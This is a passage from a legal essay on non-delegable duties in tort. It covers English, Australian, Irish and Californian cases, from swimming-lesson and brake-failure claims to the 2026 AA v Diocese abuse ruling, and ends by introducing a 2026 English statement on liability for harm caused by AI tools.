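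*Hughes v Rattan* (2022) had the opposite result. A patient sued the former owner of a dental practice over National Health Service treatment by self-employed associate dentists. The Court of Appeal held that the owner was not vicariously liable. The associates could decide how much they worked, could work elsewhere and made their own clinical decisions, so their position was not akin to employment. But the owner did owe the patient a non-delegable duty, because she was a patient of his practice and he had undertaken to provide her treatment and delegated it to the associates.

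The owner's lawyers argued that an ordinary adult at the dentist is not especially vulnerable. The court replied that Lord Sumption had listed patients as vulnerable, so the patient did not have to prove any further weakness. She also did not have to be in custody as a schoolchild is, because being in the owner's care was enough. This makes the test easier to satisfy than Low had expected. An adult who can leave the chair has much more control over her situation than Annie had, and most businesses that provide personal care could owe the same duty.

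Irish courts have also used the test. *Morrissey v Health Service Executive* (2020) concerned outside laboratories that had misread cervical smear tests for a national screening programme. The trial judge accepted Lord Sumption's five features, and the Irish Supreme Court upheld the health service's own liability. The health service had undertaken to screen these women, unlike the hospital in *Farraj*, which had not been treating the patient and was not held liable for its laboratory.

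### Would schools stop offering lessons?

Tomlinson LJ, one of the majority in the Court of Appeal, feared that schools would respond to such a duty by doing less. Gilg, in *Council not under duty of care to girl injured in contractor's swimming lesson*, reports the judge's example of a child bitten by an animal on a school trip to a zoo. Tomlinson LJ thought that making the school pay for the zoo's negligence would have a "chilling effect" on its willingness to offer such trips. Kitchin LJ added that Essex would have deserved criticism if it had not hired specialists, since nobody suggested that the school's own staff could supervise swimming.

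Under the Supreme Court's test, a school is not liable for a zoo keeper's negligence, because the keeper has no control over the children and the school has not undertaken to do his job. Swimming lessons are a harder case, because the school does face a new liability for them. Lord Sumption pointed out that, until recently, schools had done most of this work through their own employees and been vicariously liable for them. On this view, the duty only restores a liability that councils had shed by outsourcing. He also said courts should impose the duty on schools only where that is fair, just and reasonable, although Low wonders what this adds once a claimant has satisfied five demanding conditions.

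The historical answer works well for a council that used to employ swimming teachers and then dismissed them to save money. It is weaker for a small school that never employed any and would have to cancel lessons if it could not use a contractor. UKSC Blog accepted that some authorities might outsource less and offer fewer services as a result, but suggested that Parliament could deal with this by giving them more money. Neither court had any evidence about how schools behave. A school can also protect itself without cancelling lessons if it requires its contractor to insure the teachers and the lifeguard, and checks that it has done so.

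### Is the duty really the school's own?

Essex had no part in teaching the lesson, but the law treats it as having broken a duty of its own. Some lawyers think this is a fiction. Glanville Williams, a Welsh legal scholar, attacked the idea of non-delegable duties in a 1956 article, *Liability for Independent Contractors*. He complained that judges announced them without explaining why they arose, but he objected mainly because he believed only the person at fault should pay. He thought that contractors were often richer than the people who hired them, and that the occasional contractor who could not pay was too small a problem to justify complicated rules. Lady Hale replied that large organisations now outsource work to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance, and Ms Burlinson is a good example.

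The doctrine's history gives some support to the view that it is vicarious liability under another name. Under the rule of common employment, English employers were once not vicariously liable when one employee injured another. In 1937 the House of Lords avoided this rule by holding that an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work was personal and non-delegable. Parliament abolished common employment in 1948, but the courts kept the duty and later applied it to contractors. *Supreme Court closes another vicarious liability loophole* (Dickinson and Nicholson, 2015) describes *Woodland* itself as filling a gap in vicarious liability. Low asks whether the two doctrines should merge, since they produce the same practical result.

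In 2006 Christian Witting, an academic lawyer, openly defended the doctrine as a limited form of strict liability. Low rejects that label because liability still requires somebody to have been careless.

Other lawyers accept that the duty is a real one. Laws LJ thought it departed less from ordinary negligence than vicarious liability does, because the person who pays is at least the person who owed the duty. Robert Stevens, another academic, also regards non-delegable duties as the defendant's own. In his view, lawyers misdescribe vicarious liability instead, because the law attributes the employee's acts to the employer, not merely liability for them. John Murphy traces non-delegable duties to an assumption of responsibility, but he allows courts to impute one to a defendant who did not volunteer, for instance because the defendant created an exceptional risk. A sceptic could fairly ask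 what responsibility such a defendant has assumed.

The cases favour the view that the doctrines differ. In *Armes* the council was vicariously liable but owed no non-delegable duty, and in *Hughes* the practice owner owed such a duty but was not vicariously liable.

The difference affected how much Essex had to pay. After losing to Annie, the council asked the court to make Ms Maxwell reimburse it in full, as a court may order an employee to do when her blameless employer has had to pay for her negligence. In the High Court's *Woodland v Maxwell & Ors* (2015), Blake J refused because Ms Maxwell was not the council's employee, and the council should not pass on all of its personal responsibility just because she had an insurer. He ordered her to contribute one third. But he reached that figure by comparing her fault with Ms Burlinson's, since the council itself was not at fault. The council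 had to pay the remaining two thirds, which was in effect the share of Ms Burlinson, the uninsured teacher.

### The comparison with contract

Lord Sumption supported the duty by analogy with contract. Someone who contracts to do a job carefully normally promises that it will be done carefully, whoever does it. A fee-paying school is therefore already liable to its pupils for a swimming contractor's carelessness. He saw no rational reason why a state school providing the same lesson should escape liability because nobody had paid it a fee.

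Lady Hale imagined three girls, each injured through carelessness in a swimming lesson. Amelia goes to an expensive private school and can rely on the school's contract. Belinda's school is part of a large authority that employs its own swimming teachers, so the authority is vicariously liable. Clara goes to a small state school that uses a contractor, and without a non-delegable duty she has no claim against the school. Lady Hale doubted that ordinary people would understand why Clara should be worse off.

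Jonathan Morgan, in *Liability for Independent Contractors in Contract and Tort*, finds the analogy unconvincing. People who pay for a promise often get more than the law gives everyone else, because they have paid for it. He cites a case about fire brigades. A public brigade generally owes a householder no duty to answer her call, but a private company that had taken her money and promised to come would be liable if it didn't. Morgan also does not think that "assumption of responsibility" makes up for the lack of a contract. Essex made no promise to Annie, and when judges impute a responsibility to a defendant, they are imposing it. He would prefer courts to ask openly whether organisations should be vicariously liable for their contractors.

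The best reply is that the duty can be justified without the analogy. Contract law shows that a duty to see that others take care is coherent. Lord Sumption gave another example, that people who look after someone else's goods may be liable for the conduct of anyone they hand them to, even without a contract. Essex owed such a duty because it had taken charge of a child who had to be there and could not choose her teacher. A householder who telephones the fire brigade is not in that position. Morgan is right that this is a policy judgment, but his own proposal also requires one, and a wider one. If schools were vicariously liable for their contractors in general, a judge would need a new reason why the school is not liable when the zoo's animal bites the child.

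## A duty to keep the brakes working: Maloney v Rath

Essex County Council was liable for the negligence of Annie Woodland's teacher because it had taken charge of Annie. Kathleen Maloney had no such connection with Ramona Rath, a stranger whose car hit hers. The California Supreme Court still held that Rath owed Maloney a non-delegable duty, because a car with bad brakes is dangerous to anyone near it.

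### The collision

Maloney had stopped in a left-turn lane to wait for the signal. Rath turned into the lane behind her and stepped on the brake pedal, but a hydraulic hose had ruptured and the brakes failed. Rath had no warning of the failure.

About three months before the accident, Peter Evanchik, of Pete's Chevron Station, had completely overhauled the brakes. Two weeks before the accident, after another collision, Rath's husband had Evanchik inspect and repair the car, but Evanchik did nothing to the brakes. Rath's own expert testified that the overhaul had left the hose rubbing against the right front wheel until the hose wore through. A qualified person who inspected the brakes would have seen the fault.

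Maloney lost at trial and appealed. In *Maloney v. Rath*, Chief Justice Traynor (1968) started from the state's Vehicle Code, which required every car to have adequate brakes in good working order. Read literally, the Code imposed a duty of result. But ten years earlier, in *Alarid v. Vanier*, the court had held that a breach of the Code only raises a presumption of negligence, which a driver can rebut by showing that she did what a prudent person who wanted to obey the law would have done. Rath had rebutted it, because she had paid for an overhaul and only a mechanic could have noticed what was wrong with it.

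Maloney therefore needed a rule that would make a careful driver pay. She proposed either strict liability for brake failures or a non-delegable duty to take reasonable care of the brakes.

### Why the court refused strict liability

Traynor acknowledged a growing dissatisfaction with negligence law as a way of compensating people hurt by cars. He wrote that a court might be tempted to adopt strict liability if every case were as simple as Maloney's, but he worried about the cases that would follow.

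Traynor asked who would be strictly liable to whom in two hypothetical cases. In the first, one car's brake lights fail and so do the brakes of the car behind it, whose driver could have stopped with his handbrake if the lights had warned him in time. In the second, a pedestrian stumbles on a broken pavement, and a motorist with the right of way swerves across the centre line to avoid him and hits an oncoming car that is speeding.

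Negligence law has rules for such accidents, including rules about victims who were careless themselves. Strict liability would need its own rules, which courts would have to work out one case at a time. Until then, nobody could predict what a claim was worth, so settlements would stall and injured people would wait longer for their money. Traynor thought only the legislature could avoid this, by enacting a complete scheme.

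This argument concerns what courts can do well and leaves open whether strict liability would be fairer. Traynor conceded that courts often change the law despite the uncertainty this causes, but road accidents are so common that uncertainty about liability for them would affect a great many people.

### Why the duty stayed with the driver

A non-delegable duty avoids that difficulty because it leaves the rules of negligence in place. The claimant must still prove that somebody was careless, and the only change is that the owner is liable for the mechanic's carelessness. Nobody had raised this possibility in *Alarid*.

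Traynor found support in the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts. Section 423 covers a person whose activity threatens a grave risk of death or serious injury unless the equipment is carefully maintained. If she hires a contractor to maintain it, she is liable for his negligence as though she had done the work herself. Under section 424, a person required by statute or regulation to provide specified safeguards for others is liable if her contractor fails to provide them. Both sections applied to Rath, since badly maintained cars can kill and the legislature had written rules about brakes for that reason.

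Traynor also thought the result was fair. The owner benefits most from the car, and the cost of insuring against accidents is properly part of the cost of driving. She chooses the mechanic and can insist on one who can pay for his mistakes. The public also has a strong interest in working brakes. Most of these reasons would equally support strict liability, since Rath benefits just as much from her car when a hose bursts through nobody's fault. To explain why she is liable only when someone was careless, Traynor has to rely on his earlier point about the limits of what courts can do.

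The court ordered a new trial on damages only. One of the seven judges dissented.

### When nobody was careless

Suppose instead that Evanchik had fitted the hose properly, but it had a flaw that no reasonable inspection would have found. Rath would still have to pay under strict liability, but not under the court's rule, just as the householder did not have to pay for the hidden flaw in her slate.

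A car owner may find it difficult to prove that nobody who worked on her brakes was careless. In a companion case, the Supreme Court of California considered a brake line that someone had once repaired with solder. An expert called the soldering "very amateurish", but there was no evidence of who had done it or when, or whether a reasonable inspection would have revealed the problem. Because the law presumes negligence from the brake failure, gaps like these count against the owner rather than the person she hit.

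In *Harris v. Irish Truck Lines* (1974), the defendants complained to the Supreme Court of California that they had to prove the actual cause of a brake failure to rebut the presumption. The more proof of the cause a court demands, the closer the rule comes to strict liability, even if the court calls it something else.

### Duties that rest on danger

Low explains that Lord Sumption recognised two kinds of non-delegable duty in *Woodland*. His five features belong to the kind that arises from a relationship, and they would not have helped Maloney, who was never in Rath's care. The other kind arises when someone hires a contractor for unusually hazardous work. Lord Sumption thought that whether a person can delegate a duty does not simply depend on how risky the activity is, because ordinary negligence law already demands more care as the risk increases.

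Rath's case shows why that may not be enough. Even if a court had demanded great care from her personally, she would not have noticed a badly fitted hose. The court could have required her to pay a second mechanic to check the first one's work, but few drivers would think that reasonable.

American law has a longer list of exceptions. Section 409 of the Restatement (Second) states the independent-contractor rule, and sections 410 to 429 set out the exceptions. A Minnesota court said in 1937, according to a footnote by the law firm Haynes Boone, that the rule was by then important mainly as a preamble to its exceptions. Some exceptions concern the hirer's own fault, such as choosing an incompetent contractor. Others, including the two that Traynor used, apply even if the hirer did nothing wrong.

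Sections 57 to 65 of the Restatement (Third), on physical and emotional harm, now cover the second group. Section 58, which the New York Courts quoted in a 2026 decision, describes the hirer's liability as vicarious. This puts the American Law Institute on the side that says such duties are not really the delegator's own. The section applies to abnormally dangerous activities, which are not in common use and carry a highly significant risk even when everybody takes reasonable care. Driving to work is too common to qualify. Section 58 goes further than the duty in *Maloney* because it applies even if the contractor was not careless.

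### Peculiar risk

Many American cases concern a less extreme kind of danger. Section 416 of the Restatement (Second) applies when a person hires a contractor for work that she should recognise as likely to create a "peculiar risk" of physical harm unless someone takes special precautions. If the contractor carelessly fails to take them, she is liable, even if the contract required him to.

The risk has to come from the work itself and go beyond the everyday risks of other people's carelessness, but it need not be rare or extreme. Suppose a shopkeeper hires a builder to dig a trench across the pavement. The builder leaves it unfenced and unlit, and a pedestrian falls in. The shopkeeper is liable, because anyone who orders a trench in a pavement should expect that danger. If the builder speeds on his way to the shop and hits a cyclist, the shopkeeper is not liable, because every driver poses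 that risk, whatever job he is driving to.

Some peculiar risks come from people instead of equipment. In *Stout v. Warren* (Stephens, 2012), Larry Stout was severely injured when a bail bond company's subcontractor apprehended him. The Washington Supreme Court held that catching fugitive defendants poses a peculiar risk of physical harm. The dissent agreed but considered that liability would not serve the purpose of the exception on those facts.

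California does not hold a hirer liable for a contractor's negligence when the victim is the contractor's own employee. Workers' compensation already covers the employee and protects the contractor from being sued. The Supreme Court of California explained in *Toland v. Sunland Housing Group, Inc.* (1998) that allowing a claim against the hirer would expose the hirer to greater liability than the contractor who was actually negligent.

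### Collateral negligence

A delegator under a non-delegable duty is not liable for everything her contractor does carelessly on the job. The traditional exclusion is for "collateral" negligence. Paterson explains in *Rylands v Fletcher into Negligence* that this exclusion separates risks inherent in the work from risks in the way the contractor happens to do it. Lord Sumption makes much the same distinction for schools and hospitals in his fifth feature.

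Rath's duty was to maintain her brakes. Evanchik's negligence in fitting the hose falls within that duty, because a careless brake repair can make the brakes fail. If he had dropped a wrench on another customer's foot during the overhaul, his negligence would have been collateral. The customer could have sued him or perhaps the garage, but not Rath.

Other examples are harder, such as a welder's sparks setting fire to something nearby. One lawyer can argue that sparks are in the nature of welding, and another that the welder should have cleared the area first. Almost all carelessness lies in how someone does a job, so the result depends heavily on how the court describes the job. The High Court of Australia still quoted the exclusion for "casual or collateral" negligence in a 2007 case about road authorities, although a majority of the court had cited criticism of the word "collateral" as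 question-begging in a 1994 case about welding.

### Two welding fires

In *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones Pty Ltd* (1994), a company called General Jones kept frozen vegetables in a Tasmanian port authority's coolrooms. The authority's independent contractor was welding without guards near stacked cartons of Isolite, an insulating material that burns fiercely if a flame touches it long enough to ignite it. The cartons caught fire, and the fire spread to the coolrooms and damaged the vegetables.

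General Jones could have relied on *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case that imposed liability without negligence. Blackburn, the judge who later decided the case of the shared wall, had written that anyone who brings something likely to do mischief onto his land "must keep it in at his peril". Later courts limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land but disagreed about which uses counted. They had ruled both ways on water, gas, electricity and even high explosives.

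Five of the seven High Court judges absorbed the rule into negligence. To keep neighbours from losing much protection, they held that the care a person must take increases with the danger, sometimes until it is practically a guarantee of safety. For the same reason, they held that an occupier who allows dangerous work on its premises has a non-delegable duty to people outside. Like pupils and patients, those people depend on someone else's precautions, and they may not even know what is happening next door. The port authority was therefore liable for the welder's negligence. The two dissenting judges thought the change would weaken the security *Rylands* had given neighbours.

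Paterson broadly welcomes the decision but doubts some of the reasons for it. The majority argued that an occupier can choose its contractor carefully and bear the financial risk. She replies that an ordinary duty already requires careful selection, and that a contractor's inability to pay cannot by itself justify making someone else liable. Traynor has a partial answer. He also wanted to find a defendant who could pay, but he looked for one among the people whose activities had caused the harm.

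Paterson also thinks the majority's test for danger is somewhat circular. Under that test, work is dangerous if a reasonable person would consider special precautions necessary, given how likely an accident is and how bad it could be, but most work is dangerous if done carelessly. The High Court had rejected a separate doctrine of "extra-hazardous" acts in earlier cases, and Paterson finds it hard to see how the new duty differs from that doctrine. A law firm's *Case Note* (2008) reports that the New South Wales Court of Appeal later rejected the doctrine too, and treats that decision as a departure from *Burnie*.

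The English Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in a similar case, *Biffa Waste Services Ltd v Maschinenfabrik Ernst Hese GmbH* (Burnton, 2008). Outokumpu, a Swedish company, supplied a ball mill for a recycling plant under construction in Leicester. The mill was a rotating drum containing some 50 tonnes of steel balls that broke up household waste. Outokumpu used a subcontractor's welders to modify it. In June 2004 a spark ignited combustible material in the drum, and a fire broke out during a tea break. None of Outokumpu's employees was in the country at the time.

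The trial judge held Outokumpu liable, partly because he thought welding near combustible material was ultra-hazardous. The Court of Appeal disagreed, according to Estates Gazette's *Biffa Waste Services Ltd and another v Maschinenfabrik Ernst Hese GmbH*. The court thought it irrational to count the nearby material, which made the work more dangerous, but ignore the precautions that would have made it safe. The activity was welding, which is not ultra-hazardous. The court wanted to keep the category as narrow as possible and confined it to activities that are exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take.

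The Australian court included the cartons in its description of the work, while the English court left out the combustible waste. The English approach is easier to predict, because a company knows before it hires a welder that welding does not count as exceptionally dangerous. But it excludes dangers that careful work would remove, which are the ones victims most need the duty to cover. Under the *Biffa* test alone, Rath would not have been liable, because a brake overhaul is not exceptionally dangerous when a mechanic does it properly.

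In *Kelli Brandenburg v. Robert Luethi* (2014), the Wisconsin Supreme Court took nearly the opposite view. It treated an activity as inherently dangerous if harm is a naturally expected risk and precautions could reduce that risk to a reasonable level. The court wanted to put liability on the people best placed to take those precautions. For a duty to ensure that care is taken, this test works better than the English one, because such a duty only helps when care would have made a difference. But the test also covers much more ordinary work, so courts have to be stricter about what counts as a naturally expected risk.

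### Who pays in the end

Although Rath was liable to Maloney, she might not finally bear the loss. Traynor pointed out that an owner is free to demand an indemnity from her mechanic. If Rath has to pay Maloney $10,000, she can claim that sum from Evanchik, either under a promise to reimburse her, if she obtained one, or because he did the overhaul carelessly. If he pays in full, he bears the loss he caused. Maloney does not have to wait for Rath's claim or take part in it.

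Recovery is not always complete. In Essex's case, the lifeguard had to contribute only a third. An indemnity is also of little use if the person who owes it cannot pay. In *Biffa*, one contractor admitted that it had to indemnify the company above it in the chain for any liability to Biffa, but that contractor and the welders' employer were both insolvent. If Evanchik had been insolvent, Rath or her insurer would have had to bear the whole loss, although she had done nothing wrong.

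## When the delegate commits a deliberate crime: AA v Diocese of Maitland-Newcastle

The mechanic who fitted Ramona Rath's brake hose and the two women in charge of Annie Woodland's swimming lesson were careless, but they did not mean to hurt anyone. In *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church for the Diocese* (2026), the delegate was a priest who sexually abused a child. The High Court of Australia had to decide whether a duty to ensure that other people take care covers a crime that one of them commits deliberately.

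### The claim

In 1969 Father Ronald Pickin was acting as parish priest at St Patrick's Church in Wallsend, New South Wales. He also taught scripture at the local state high school, where one of the pupils was a thirteen-year-old boy the courts call AA. On Friday nights Pickin invited AA and other boys to the presbytery, the priest's house, and gave them alcohol and cigarettes. He sexually assaulted AA there about six times.

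Pickin is dead, and AA sued the Diocese of Maitland-Newcastle in 2024. The trial judge found the Diocese vicariously liable for the assaults and negligent, and she awarded AA $636,480. AA lost on both grounds in the New South Wales Court of Appeal. By then the High Court had confined vicarious liability to employers in *Bird v DP*, a case about another priest, and AA accepted that this ended his vicarious liability claim. The Court of Appeal held that the Diocese had not owed him an ordinary duty of care either.

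That left the non-delegable duty, which does not depend on employment. But the Court of Appeal had to follow *New South Wales v Lepore* (2003), in which the High Court had ruled out such a duty for intentional crimes. On 11 February 2026 the High Court overruled *Lepore* by five to two and held the Diocese liable.

### What Lepore had decided

The claimants in *Lepore* said that teachers at state primary schools had sexually assaulted them in the 1960s and 1970s, when they were between seven and ten. Under Australian law, a school authority already owed its pupils a non-delegable duty. Four of the seven judges held that a teacher's intentional crime could not put the authority in breach of that duty.

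Chief Justice Gleeson (not the Justice Gleeson who sat in *AA*) thought that deliberate crime involved more than a failure to take care. He also worried that claimants would use the duty to get around the limits of vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable only for wrongs committed in the course of employment. He thought a duty that made schools liable for every injury a teacher inflicted, accidental or intentional, would be too broad and too demanding.

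Justices Gummow and Hayne argued that if a school had to pay whenever a teacher attacked a pupil, its duty would be to guarantee that nobody it engaged harmed the child. A court would no longer have to ask whether the school could have prevented the attack, and the school would become the pupil's insurer.

This argument has some merit. A school is not liable for an accident that happens even though the teacher took care, but a teacher who assaults a child cannot have taken care. So when a delegate injures someone on purpose, a duty that care be taken and a duty of result lead to the same outcome.

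The Diocese also argued that the High Court should not overrule *Lepore* because it was clear and longstanding, and because judges and legislators had developed the law of vicarious liability with it in mind. The Court is reluctant to overrule its own decisions, but the majority thought that *Lepore* had never rested on a settled line of cases, that the judges who decided it had given different reasons, and that no parliament had relied on it.

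### Why a deliberate injury is a failure of care

In a joint judgment, Chief Justice Gageler and Justices Jagot and Beech-Jones treated negligence as conduct that falls below the standard of a reasonable person, whatever the person was thinking at the time. A teacher who fails to notice that a child is drowning falls below that standard, and so does a teacher who pushes the child under. If the school must ensure that its teachers take reasonable care, it has failed in both cases.

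The joint judgment rejected the complaint that this makes the school an insurer, because a pupil must still prove that the school or its delegate failed to take care. If a stranger unforeseeably attacks her despite proper supervision, the school would not be liable under this duty, though it would be under a duty of result. Gummow and Hayne were therefore right about attacks by the school's own delegates, but wrong to think the duty had lost all connection with negligence.

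Under *Lepore*, a school was liable if a careless teacher let an outsider abuse a pupil, but not if the teacher abused the pupil. Lord Reed had said in *Armes*, the English case about foster parents, that this "can hardly be right", though he rejected a non-delegable duty there for other reasons. Justice Edelman drew a comparison with property law, under which someone who takes charge of another person's goods may have to pay if a delegate steals them. In *Morris v C W Martin & Sons Ltd* (1966), for example, a cleaning firm's employee stole a customer's fur. After *Lepore*, a school that took charge of a child and her coat could have been liable for the theft of the coat but not for an assault on the child. Edelman quoted Robert Stevens, who had called the decision "indefensible" and compared the school to a seller of canned soup who escapes liability because the manufacturer deliberately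 poisoned the soup.

The majority answered Chief Justice Gleeson's worry about vicarious liability more briefly. Non-delegable duties and vicarious liability have different conditions, so a claimant who satisfies the conditions of one is not evading those of the other. An employer can also be vicariously liable for an employee's crime, so it is odd to exclude crimes from a duty that is supposed to be more demanding than ordinary negligence.

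It was harder to explain why an institution should pay if it could have done nothing to stop the crime. Justice McHugh, who dissented in *Lepore*, had said that a school can screen its staff, inspect classrooms unannounced, forbid teachers to see a pupil alone, and encourage people to report odd behaviour. The joint judgment adopted his list and added that a foreseeable risk can usually be reduced. But the claimant does not have to prove that any of these measures would have worked. Justice Gordon, who also wrote separately, held the institution responsible whether or not it had any practical way of preventing the injury.

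This affected what AA had to prove about causation. In the Court of Appeal, Justice Leeming had doubted whether the precautions AA proposed would have made any difference to Pickin. That doubt can defeat a claim that a defendant breached a duty to take reasonable care itself. Under the non-delegable duty, the joint judgment compared what happened with what would have happened if Pickin had not assaulted AA, so causation was hard to dispute.

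It also explains why Pickin's free choice did not count as an intervening act. An intervening act, however deliberate, has to come between the defendant's breach and the harm. AA did not need to prove an earlier breach by the bishop, because the assault was itself the breach.

### When the duty arises

Six of the seven judges agreed on the general test from *Kondis v State Transport Authority* (1984). The defendant must have undertaken the care, supervision or control of another person or their property, or be so placed as to assume a particular responsibility for their safety.

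Justice Steward was one of the six judges who agreed on the *Kondis* test, but he dissented on the Diocese's liability. *High Court expands institutional liability for historic child abuse* (Panagoda and Gorman, 2026) names Justice Gleeson as the other dissenter. The joint judgment does not list Justice Gleeson among the judges who agreed on the test. The five majority judges agreed that a deliberate act can breach the duty, and the joint judgment lists neither dissenter as agreeing with them.

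The joint judgment applied the test by comparing the Diocese with a school. Both arrange for other adults to deal with children and know that children are vulnerable to adults in authority. Parents entrust their children to the teacher or priest but have no say in choosing or supervising that person. The institution also has purposes of its own, such as meeting a statutory duty to educate or spreading a religion. The judges called such a relationship "instrumental" and contrasted it with the relationship between parent and child. The contrast helps explain why parents do not owe their own children a duty of this kind, a point that had worried Lord Reed in *Armes*.

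On this reasoning, the Diocese had to ensure reasonable care for any child who was under a priest's care, supervision or control because the priest was acting, or purporting to act, as a priest. Assaulting AA was no part of a priest's work, and the trial judge had found that the Friday nights were not church events, but the joint judgment focused on how AA had come to be in Pickin's care. AA had met Pickin in scripture class and at first thought the invitation was for religious instruction. His parents let him go because Pickin was the priest.

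Pickin's motives did not help the Diocese, because AA was already in his care when Pickin acted on them. The auditor's vendetta in *Morrison* did count against the claimants, but that case concerned a different question.

The role the Diocese assigned to the priest still limits the duty. If a priest looks after his nephew for a weekend, the child is with him because they are related, so his diocese has no responsibility. But the judges saw no reason to limit the duty to church property. They thought it could apply in a classroom, the priest's own car or the child's home, if he was there in his role as priest. It could also apply if a priest let somebody else injure the child.

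The injury must also be reasonably foreseeable. The Diocese argued that nobody in its position in 1969 could have foreseen that Pickin would sexually abuse a child. According to the joint judgment, a foreseeable risk of any kind of personal injury was enough, provided it was not far-fetched or fanciful. The three judges added that a bishop could have foreseen even sexual abuse by a priest. Father Dillon, an expert witness, said that such crimes were virtually unknown to ordinary Catholics at the time but that some bishops would have known of complaints. The Diocese's bishop had spoken to another priest in 1954 about an allegation of sexual activity involving children. AA did not have to show that the bishop had any reason to suspect Pickin.

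### Where the majority disagreed

Justice Gordon gave foreseeability a smaller role. She thought the duty arises from the relationship, even if the institution could not foresee the harm, and that foreseeability matters only when the court asks whether the delegate failed to take care. Her approach made no difference to AA, but it could matter to a claimant whose injury the institution had no reason to expect, because a delegate who hurts someone on purpose will nearly always have foreseen the injury.

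Gordon also rejected AA's claim in ordinary negligence, that the Diocese had failed to take reasonable care itself. AA had not proved that the Diocese ought to have known that Pickin was a danger to children, or that a reasonable diocese in the late 1960s would have taken the steps AA proposed. On her reasoning, AA still won on the same evidence because the Diocese also had a duty to ensure that care was taken.

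The judges in the majority also disagreed about how far the duty extends. Gordon confined it to child parishioners in a priest's care at the presbytery and left other places and other children for later cases. Edelman said it covered child parishioners invited onto diocesan premises and in the care of the priest in control of the parish. Only the three judges who wrote jointly clearly extended it to any child, Catholic or not, and to any place. A claimant whom a priest abused in his car or on a camping trip therefore can't assume that a majority of the High Court of Australia has held that the duty covers her case.

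### Assumed and imposed duties

Justice Edelman thought that lawyers had confused two kinds of duty in tort. The law imposes some duties on everyone, whether or not they have agreed to anything. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), for example, the House of Lords held that a manufacturer must take care not to injure the people who use its products. Other duties arise because a person has assumed responsibility for someone by making a promise, starting a task or taking up a position. Edelman gave the example of a surgeon who sets a child's broken arm badly. The child can sue him even though her father paid, because the surgeon took on her care. Duties of this second kind share historical roots with contract.

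Justice Gordon used a similar division. A person who sees someone assaulting a child has no common-law duty to step in, unless he helped to create the danger or has taken on responsibility for the child. If he has taken on responsibility, a court must then ask whether he undertook only to be careful himself or to ensure that care is taken. Gordon and Edelman both concluded that the Diocese had undertaken to ensure that care was taken. It had appointed Pickin, expected him to spend time with young people and given him control of the presbytery, and AA's parents had trusted him with their son on that basis.

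This account explains fairly well why the duty has limits. The court asks what the institution took on, and that determines which children, places and injuries the duty covers. The account also makes the result look less harsh. Gordon thinks it can hardly be unjust to hold an institution to what it has undertaken by its own conduct.

A sceptic will say that the Diocese never undertook such a duty, as Morgan said of Essex. No bishop in 1969 announced that he would answer for his priests' crimes. Edelman replies that courts judge an undertaking objectively, from words, conduct and position, as they do in contract. He concedes that every legal duty is imposed in the sense that a court has to recognise it. The joint judgment uses the language of both assumption and imposition, first considering whether the Diocese had assumed a particular responsibility and then referring to imposing a duty on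 it.

The distinction holds despite the objection, because an institution that takes charge of a child differs from a passer-by who does not. But it does not account for every non-delegable duty. Ramona Rath's duty to keep her brakes working, for example, is hard to describe as assumed, so Gordon's statement that a non-delegable duty "is an assumed duty" suits schools, hospitals and dioceses better than drivers.

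### How many institutions it may reach

Foster (2026), in *Strict liability for abuse committed by non-employees*, reads *AA* as expanding the strict liability of churches and other organisations that care for children. Gordon accepted the word "strict" in the sense that the institution itself need not have been negligent. The joint judgment denied that the liability was absolute. These descriptions are compatible because the Diocese can be liable without being at fault itself, but only if the priest was at fault. The duty also covers a priest who carelessly injures a child, so it is broader than Foster's description of it as a duty to ensure that nobody entrusted with the children's care abuses them.

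In *Lepore*, Chief Justice Gleeson found it difficult to see what kind of relationship involving the care of children would not create a non-delegable duty. The joint judgment in *AA* said that this concern should not be lightly dismissed, but that it was no reason to exclude crimes in particular. The concern remains fair. A sports club or scout group has children in its care for its own purposes, and it often relies on volunteers, for whose wrongs it is not vicariously liable under *Bird*. If courts extend the comparison with schools to such groups, many claimants who can't rely on vicarious liability after *Bird* will be able to sue for breach of a non-delegable duty instead. Edelman expected the overruling of *Lepore* to have a significant effect on claims about past abuse.

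A child who relies on *AA* also has to show that the institution had taken responsibility for her safety. Vicarious liability has no such condition, so an employer may be liable to a stranger.

### Why AA received less money

Late in the appeal, a disagreement emerged between the parties about the Civil Liability Act 2002, a New South Wales statute that limits damages for personal injury. Under section 3B, most of the Act does not apply to a person's liability for his own sexual assaults, or for other acts he intended to cause injury. The limits would therefore not have protected Pickin if he had been a defendant. New South Wales courts had extended this exemption to employers vicariously liable for such acts, so AA's original award was not subject to the limits.

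AA argued that the Diocese should be in the same position. He relied on section 5Q, under which a court determines the extent of liability for breach of a non-delegable duty as if it were vicarious liability for the delegate's negligence. He said that if the court had to treat the Diocese's liability as vicarious, the exemption for intentional acts should apply to the Diocese as well.

The High Court of Australia rejected this argument. The Diocese was liable for its own failure to ensure that reasonable care was taken, and it had not itself committed or intended an assault. Gordon also found the argument self-contradictory. A court must first use section 3B to decide whether the rest of the Act, including section 5Q, applies. If section 5Q brought the Diocese within the exemption, section 5Q would no longer apply, yet the argument depends on it. A government-commissioned review had proposed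 section 5Q in 2002 to stop claimants from using non-delegable duties to avoid the Act.

AA's damages therefore fell to $335,960, made up of $90,480 for economic loss and $245,480 for other harm. He lost nearly half of the original award because the wrong was legally the Diocese's own. If Pickin had been an employee and the Diocese vicariously liable for his crimes, the limits would not have applied.

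The legislature had already created a separate duty for organisations responsible for children, but it applies only to abuse committed after section 6F of the Act came into force in 2018. The section requires an organisation to take reasonable precautions to prevent people associated with it from abusing a child. If abuse occurs in connection with the organisation's responsibility for the child, the law presumes that the organisation broke this duty unless it proves that it took such precautions. Liability under the section therefore depends on the organisation's own care. Gordon held that the section does not displace the common-law duty, so an organisation that proves it took every reasonable precaution may still have to pay for the same abuse.

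## When the delegate is an AI tool: the 2026 English statement on AI harms

Every delegate in the cases so far was a person the victim could have sued, at least in theory. A hospital that uses software to read its scans has given part of its work to something nobody can sue. In July 2026 a group of English lawyers set out how private law deals with harm caused by AI. They concluded that nobody is vicariously liable for what the software does, but the hospital's non-delegable duty to its patients still applies.

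### Who wrote the statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026. Six lawyers led by the barrister Matthew Lavy KC drafted it, with advice from eight outside experts. The Taskforce's chairman is Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls is one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, and two other judges are members, according to 5RB's *'Liability for AI Harms' Legal Statement published*.

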